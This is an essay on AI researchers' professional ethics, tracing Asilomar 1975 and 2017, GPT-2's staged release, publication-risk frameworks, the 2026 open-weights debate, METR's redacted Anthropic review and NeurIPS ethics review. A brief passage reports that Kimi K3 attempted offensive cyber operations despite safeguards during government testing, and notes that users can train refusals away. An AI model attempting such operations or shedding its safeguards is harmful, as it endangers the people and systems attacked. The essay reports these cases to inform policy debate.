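# The professional ethics and responsibilities of AI researchers

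## The 2015 question and the two Asilomar conferences

Professional ethics covers the duties people have because of their work and expertise, beyond the duties everyone has. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's secrets, and an engineer must not approve a bridge she knows is weak. There is much less agreement about what AI researchers owe and to whom. So far they have mostly worked this out through self-governance, meaning rules that a research community sets and applies to itself without a law requiring it. They have held conferences to agree on principles, delayed releasing models, asked each other to write about the harms their papers might cause, and signed open letters, some of them against their own employers.

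The usual wording of the question dates from 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on the future of AI and published an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* had already printed in 2015, gave examples of the research the signatories wanted. Much of the article is technical, on topics such as how to prove that a system meets its specification. But under the heading "Professional ethics", Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI.

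"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left the question open and named four projects that had taken it up. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, had convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09 and had just announced a committee on AI's impact and ethical issues. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, had published its Principles of Robotics. Stanford had announced a One Hundred Year Study of AI. All four projects were limited to study or advice, and none gave anyone the power to stop an experiment.

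A few lines further on, Russell and colleagues proposed six criteria for judging a policy on AI:

1. Can anyone verify that people comply?
2. Can anyone enforce it?
3. Does it reduce risk?
4. Does it leave desirable technology free to develop?
5. Will the people whose support it needs adopt it?
6. Can it adapt as circumstances change?

They had public policy in mind, but the list works just as well for rules that researchers make for themselves, where the first two criteria are usually the hard ones to meet.

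Older professions enforce their ethics through institutions. A doctor needs a licence to practise, the licence comes with a binding code, and a disciplinary body can revoke it. AI research has none of this. Anyone with the means may train a model, and no board can strike a researcher off. Researchers do have learned societies with codes of conduct. The best known code is the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in its current form in 2018. It requires members to avoid harm, evaluate systems thoroughly, and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. The ACM can expel a member who violates it, but membership is voluntary and an expelled researcher can keep working in the field.

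FLI's companion to the priorities document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, pointed to an example from biology, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). It said the conference's policies had contributed to the field's "sterling safety record" without significantly holding it back, and asked what the equivalent for AI would be.

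### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, was alarmed and contacted Berg. Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had never planned to put his hybrid molecules into bacteria, and he held off further work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs the episode from Mertz's side. In that account, putting SV40 genes into bacteria was her project, Berg at first saw no real danger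 in it, and Mertz told him she would drop it, partly out of unease about genetic engineering itself. In both accounts, the experiment stopped because people listened to a colleague's objection, although no rule required them to stop.

Two years later the technique had become easy. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer described methods for joining DNA from any two organisms. The participants were both excited and worried, and they voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences to request a committee to study the hazards. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the letter public. The Academy set up the committee and put Berg in charge.

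The committee published its own letter in *Science* in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research. The moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. The second joined the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings called plasmids that bacteria carry. They did not ask for a halt to splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacterial plasmids, but they asked colleagues to weigh such experiments carefully. They admitted to acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", asked the director of the US National Institutes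 of Health (NIH) to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone has found, all of them complied.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Alex Capron, who attended, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers bluntly warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less well-informed people would. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest assessment of the episode with AI in mind. According to Grace, a talk on legal liability on the last evening frightened the participants into producing recommendations the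 next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg were among the few who voted against.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, based their recommendations on matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four grades. For minimal risk, they considered laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench sufficient. For low risk they added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and for high risk they wanted air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and a shower on leaving. They put even more trust in biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a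 few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. They wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines and made compliance a condition of its funding. Because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, nearly every academic laboratory had to comply. Congress debated legislation but passed none, and the funding condition left little need for it.

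### How good a precedent is it?

Recombinant DNA research did turn out to be fairly safe, but it would probably have been safe without Asilomar, which weakens the claim in FLI's survey. Grace concludes that the dangers the scientists set out to avert were close to non-existent, so the safety record is poor evidence that the precautions worked. The survey says only that Asilomar "contributed", however, and part of that claim holds up. By the early 1970s, biochemists were moving into the field who treated viruses much like chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's habits. The guidelines forced them to get some training, which also protects people from ordinary pathogens.

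The scientists of 1975 did not necessarily think disaster was likely, and preparing for an unlikely disaster can be sensible. Biologists still disagree about whether those scientists should have known better.

Grace also asks what would have happened if the danger had been real, and here the precedent looks weaker. The weakened strain of *E. coli* proved hardier than its makers had believed. Containment that halves the chance of an outbreak is very useful against a stomach bug but does little against a plague. If organisms escape about once a month, Grace reckons, it delays the plague by one more month. The moratorium showed that molecular biologists would wait seven months, but it is not obvious that they would have shut down a large part of their own field if it had looked moderately dangerous. Most wanted to get on with their experiments, and a significant minority believed as a moral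 principle that nobody should constrain science.

Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary prompted reassessments. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls Asilomar a "remarkable success story" but also says that its fears "appear to have been greatly overstated". The two judgements are compatible if success means having rules that people could loosen as they learned. Asilomar does very well on that criterion, the sixth in the 2015 list, and well on the fourth. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence came in, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local recombinant DNA rules around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry there to operate. There is much less evidence on the third criterion, risk reduction.

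The organising committee had the authority to write its own recommendations whatever the conference thought, and it kept editing the text after the vote. It declined to publish a dissenting working group's views at length. Critics complained that the organisers had left out relevant experts from the health and environmental sciences. The scientists who understood the experiments best also had the most to gain from doing them, and Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked that scientists readily judged their own experiments safe and other people's doubtful.

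The organisers kept the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique off the agenda, though one working group still called for a treaty against military use. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, have defended the exclusion, saying that the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They may well be right, but that lesson is awkward for AI, because Russell and colleagues put unemployment and autonomous weapons near the top of their research priorities, and neither would have been discussed under the 1975 rule.

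Yi adds that commerce also went undiscussed. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. A few years later, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that came out of Asilomar while racing to clone the insulin gene. Private companies, which the guidelines did not bind, apparently followed them more rigorously than most universities did. Grace attributes this to social pressure, strong incentives and more money to spend on safety.

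The harshest of the anniversary verdicts is in *Taking responsibility*, where Hurlbut (2025) grants that self-regulation can win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run but argues that it has since "engendered reactive distrust". This claim about fifty years of public feeling is hard to check, but even admirers of Asilomar doubt that anyone could repeat it. Michael Imperiale, who co-wrote the "success story" editorial, said in the Michigan Public report that experts were the right people to ask when very few laboratories did this work. He no longer thinks researchers alone should have a say, now that the tools are cheap and widespread. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that a reunion in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, reached a similar view. Participants thought that opinion had become too polarised for consensus and that commercial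 interests had grown too strong for scientists to pass as neutral.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took AI researchers to Asilomar all the same, in January 2017. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes a more careful procedure for obtaining consent than the one used in 1975. Staff collected views from existing reports and condensed them into a list of principles, which they revised heavily after surveying the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small breakout groups debated the wording, added some principles and wrote competing versions of several others. A final survey measured support for every version, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

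The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues such as self-improving systems. About 5,700 people have signed the list. At an earlier count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others had signed, so about two thirds of the signatories at that point were from outside the field.

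Most of the principles describe what AI systems, or their effects on society, should be like. Four concern how researchers should behave. There should be a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Researchers and developers should foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Teams should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety standards. Those who design and build advanced AI have a stake in the moral implications of its use and misuse, and a responsibility to shape them. This last principle comes closest to answering the question of 2015, since under it researchers cannot say that what others do with their work is no concern of theirs. It leaves open what they must do. Compliance is also harder to check than in 1976, when an inspector could see whether a laboratory had an air lock. It is hard to say what would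 show that a team had a culture of trust, and the race-avoidance principle refers to safety standards without naming any.

The 90% threshold also hid a good deal of disagreement. Under the heading "Capability Caution", the signatories agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there was no consensus on them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and said he agreed, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought was a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss or a terrorist with an AI system. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, read the same principle as advice to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for it. Because the principle allows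 both readings, a laboratory cannot use it to decide which risk to work on first. To its credit, the Future of Life Institute published both comments with its account of the meeting.

Blue and Hogan object more broadly that the list is voluntary and vague, that it came out of an invitation-only meeting, and that nothing happens to a signatory who ignores it. They ask what a "healthy" exchange with policy-makers would be, given that conflict is a normal part of making policy. They are less convincing when they describe the process as a way for industry to keep control of the rules. One of the conference sessions they cite was about updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI, which doesn't fit an effort to avoid regulation, and FLI has since campaigned for licensing and even for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

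The reply to the complaint about enforcement is that FLI only wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision ("should it exist", as the staff put it) and to give later policy a starting point. By that measure the principles did have some effect. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models drew on one of them, and even Blue and Hogan accept that the principles helped set the agenda for the many lists of AI principles that followed. Most of that effect, though, was on other documents. Evidence that a laboratory changed its conduct because of the principles would matter more, but neither FLI nor its critics offer any.

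The 1974 moratorium held without enforcement. But the scientists who called for it were eminent, and they asked a small field to postpone two kinds of experiment for a matter of months while giving up the same experiments themselves. Nobody at the 2017 conference agreed to postpone anything specific.

The biologists relied on the NIH for lasting rules. It still describes its guidelines as "a term and condition of award" (NIH (2026)), and the draft policy it released in August 2026 to replace them would keep that condition. AI researchers in 2017 had no funder with comparable power over them. Companies paid for much of the leading work, so a team that skimped on safety had no grant to lose. The nearest substitute within the research community was a conference's power to reject a paper, which NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began to use for ethical purposes in 2020.

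## Whether to publish research that could be misused

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a year before NeurIPS first rejected papers on ethical grounds. The program had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of web text and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. Researchers usually released their trained models with their papers, but OpenAI released the paper and a much smaller model and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. The company called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to start a discussion of publication norms, meaning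 shared expectations about which results, code and models researchers release, when and to whom.

### GPT-2's staged release

In May OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2, which means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. The smallest version, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger versions followed, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

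Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described what OpenAI learned during the nine-month staged release of GPT-2. The team monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but nobody seemed to be doing it, and those discussing it showed little technical understanding. The team attributed most of the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that monitoring forums would not detect misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

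Outside partners studied the larger GPT-2 models. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people surveyed by Cornell University had rated that model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made the company more willing to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies extremism showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Misuse was therefore possible, but nobody had seen any, so it is unclear whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

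The delay did not keep the technology scarce for long. Two master's students at Brown University published their own replica in August, partly to show how easy it was, and other groups released larger models before November. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Much of the criticism was about how OpenAI had withheld the full model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let journalists try it while refusing it to academics, and had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a risk assessment. Independent researchers could not check the danger or work on countermeasures. Others accused the company of seeking publicity, a charge that KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed. Outsiders cannot prove a motive, but giving journalists access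 first made the charge easier to believe. The complaint about access lost some of its force once four research institutions were working with OpenAI on the larger models. EFF had also objected that there was no date for a full release, but OpenAI released the full model in November. In OpenAI's defense, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that researchers had to start considering misuse before releasing their work.

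GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model online. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 had. Concern about misuse has also shifted, from fake news towards hacking and biological weapons. Staged release also works only if nobody leaks the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

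### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first and the public later, once there is a patch. EFF called the analogy useless, because no vendor can patch society against fake news, and concluded that secrecy would gain nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) started from much the same observation in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reasoning that publication does less for the defence if there is no patch.

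They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could do anyway. Attackers gain most if they have the skill to use the result but would not have discovered it themselves. Otherwise, they gain little. Defenders gain if the result is new to them and more people then work on a remedy, provided that a remedy exists and people can adopt it cheaply.

Nearly all of these considerations favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, building by building. The case for publishing is weaker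 still in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be changed overnight. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening every phone call would be expensive and intrusive.

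Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is hard to follow for a laboratory with a competitor close behind, but without it every laboratory can use the same excuse and nobody holds anything back.

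They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They counted only deliberate misuse and left out the general benefits of open science, which might outweigh the added misuse. Their examples also come from a time when AI misuse mostly meant imitating people. Software flaws can be patched, so their framework is more favorable to publishing research on AI systems that find such flaws, at least where defenders can patch them before attackers exploit them.

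### The unilateralist's curse

Even researchers who all weigh the risks honestly can publish too much as a group. Suppose that 20 groups each hold the same dangerous result, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that any one group gets it right is 0.95. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore

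1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%, although each group is right 19 times out of 20. To bring the risk for the whole field back down to 5%, each group could afford to be wrong only about once in 390 times.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem and gave the general formula for the risk, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of agents and p is each one's chance of erring. The formula assumes that the groups err independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if all 20 groups always judged alike, the risk would fall back to 5%. The formula also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A group that expects fame or revenue from publishing will probably misjudge the risk more often, which makes a harmful release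 more likely. Finally, it assumes that one publication is enough to do the damage. With GPT-2, one was at least enough to end the scarcity, since Leahy's restraint made little difference once the students at Brown had gone ahead. EFF accurately called OpenAI's decision to withhold "unilateral", but withholding leaves other groups free to publish, while a single release makes the work available whatever the others decide.

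Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't talk, each can reason that its decision to publish matters only if all the others have held back, which suggests that it may be too optimistic. In their model, a lone agent should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. The groups can also leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, or all hold off until they have agreed on rules, as the biologists did with their 1974 moratorium.

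The obvious objection to deferring to colleagues is that deference has a poor record. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, and that scholars in earlier centuries were so deferential that some rashness did them good. The first reply is hard to test, but the second seems fair. Nobody can take back a published model, so the harm from one bad release could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

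### The case for openness

Secrecy has drawbacks even when the danger is real. Outsiders can't examine a model that is withheld or repeat an experiment without the code and data. For months EFF and everyone else had to take OpenAI's word for how dangerous GPT-2 was. Secrecy also keeps other researchers from building on a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of open multilingual models, which researchers can adapt to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

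EFF worried mainly about the concentration of power. A few laboratories already had most of the computing power and data, and the custom of publishing gave private companies a reason to share what they would otherwise keep. EFF warned that if a respected laboratory withheld work for safety reasons, others would treat this as acceptable, and research would become an arms race between corporate giants. Something like this has happened, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now depend on selling access to closed models. The decision to withhold GPT-2 probably had little to do with it, because money would have been reason enough to keep models closed.

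Companies can compromise by giving selected researchers early access. But a researcher who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish anything unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access.

Researchers wanted some review without giving up much openness. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should review work before publication when it might do harm (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The question defined review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than a power to forbid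 it. While 84% said that researchers must always publish a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. They answered in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, so their opinions concern much weaker technology than today's.

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, was working on publication norms at the same time. Solaiman and colleagues mention that the software company Salesforce had tried the Partnership's ideas when deciding to publish a language model. In its voluntary recommendations of 2021, the Partnership asked research leaders to consider possible harms early in a project, and asked conferences to widen peer review to cover them.

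### Open weights in 2026

By 2026 the dispute was mostly about open weights, the release of a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and US officials reportedly might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at the start, including Nvidia and Palantir. Willison counted 235 a little over a week later in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

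The signatories argued for access and competition in much the same terms as EFF had in 2019. On security, they wrote that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that more people examining a model will find more of its weaknesses. They admitted that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the only frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable models of its time) that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs),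 and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the signatories were thinking mainly of software, which defenders can patch, while Amodei was thinking mainly of biological viruses, against which they often have no defense. Both could be right, in which case a general rule for or against open weights would be a mistake. Neither side offered measurements, though Amodei proposed a way to get some.

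Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed. Many other signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which people run open models. Action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's products. Commercial interests are spread so evenly that they are a poor guide to who is right.

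Moonshot tried something in between with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest.

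It was still a real sacrifice. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of it unusually frank but noted that nobody outside could check the figures until the weights were released. Removing a skill also makes more sense for an open model than adding a refusal to use it, because users can train refusals away. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government institutes tested it. But anyone with enough computing power and the right data can still try to put the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot can't recall the weights if someone succeeds.

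### Safety secrets and trade secrets

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

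*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusion without most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, as many of the industry employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 did. But a company with no interest in safety would make the same redactions to protect its trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell the motive from what is missing.

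Readers can ask whether anyone independent has seen the withheld material and is free to talk about it. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but not whether each cut was justified. METR has not always examined that question. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic report from February 2026, METR noted that the company had relied heavily on non-public evidence and said it had not assessed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

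Another useful question is what a competitor could do with the withheld information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. A training method would help a rival, but it is hard to see how that caveat would. The caveat mattered to the public because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The public learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

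The contract that OpenAI offered its research partners in 2019 required them to submit a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and let OpenAI refuse permission only on safety grounds. OpenAI still decided what counted as safety, but it could not openly cite competition as a reason. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, let Anthropic redact any non-public information. A company that withholds evidence for safety reasons could limit its redactions to safety grounds, as the 2019 contract did, and let the outside reviewer decide whether each one qualifies.

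## NeurIPS impact statements and ethics review

A researcher who wants to publish at a leading conference needs other researchers' approval. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, received more than 9,400 papers in 2020 and accepted about 1,900. In machine learning, a conference paper counts for as much as a journal article does in other sciences, and *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer Review Process* (Stelmakh, 2020) notes that publications in top venues often significantly affect researchers' careers. Unlike the Asilomar AI Principles, NeurIPS can therefore make authors do things they would not otherwise do.

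Ethics review at NeurIPS cannot stop an experiment, because authors submit work they have already done. It also cannot keep a dangerous result secret, because NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before the review is finished.

### The 2020 requirement

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible benefits and harms to society. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said they could write that the section was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

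Ethics review began in the same year. An ordinary reviewer could flag a paper for ethical concerns such as an undue risk of harm or a biased dataset. If the paper had also received strong technical reviews, it went to a separate pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. The original reviewers, the area chairs above them and the programme chairs, who run the selection, then took part in the decision.

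NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, although sources disagree about whether it could. The programme chairs wrote that they had rejected the four "because of ethical considerations", in an account that Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes. The call for papers had also warned that they might do so regardless of scientific quality. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the same number of rejections, and reports that 13 papers went to the ethics reviewers and that NeurIPS accepted seven on conditions. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues), however, states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. The confusion probably comes from a narrower promise in the answers to authors,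 that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section. It could still reject a paper for ethical problems in the research itself, such as a harmful dataset.

The seven conditional acceptances required authors to discuss risks more clearly or, in some cases, to remove a problematic dataset. The chairs did not explain what was wrong with the four rejected papers. Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, commented that it was hard to separate enforcing professional ethics from rejecting papers because of their research questions. That was a fair worry in 2020, when NeurIPS had not yet published any criteria for ethics reviewers.

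### What authors wrote

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority of the 37 spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and 31 wrote it without outside help. More than three quarters believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote, though others valued being made to think. The survey was small and was shared through email lists and social media, so it may have attracted people with strong opinions. But the respondents were right that a weak statement did little harm to a paper's chances. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of this section, and about 9% of submissions lacked the statement, although the rules required it at submission.

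Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", and 10% opted out in some way. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" (4.6 per statement on average) and "negative" (3.6) to see whether authors dwelt on benefits. They admit this measure is crude, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in hospitals, without using any positive word.

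In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes. Some statements left out harms altogether, and others described benefits at length and included one caveat near the end. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), which authors often treated as good in itself without connecting it to people's lives. Bias came up in 24% of statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Only 24% indicated who should deal with the problems.

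Many of the statements were boilerplate, but even a thin paragraph is a modest improvement on what authors wrote before the rule. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever considered benefits or harms to society.

### The checklist and the ethics reviews of 2021

The 2021 programme chairs dropped the compulsory section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new checklist covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact, and one question asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors had to fill it in, but they could answer "no", and the chairs told reviewers to reward frankness about harms. Any discussion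 of harms now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. NeurIPS also issued ethics guidelines, so authors could find out in advance what an ethics reviewer might object to.

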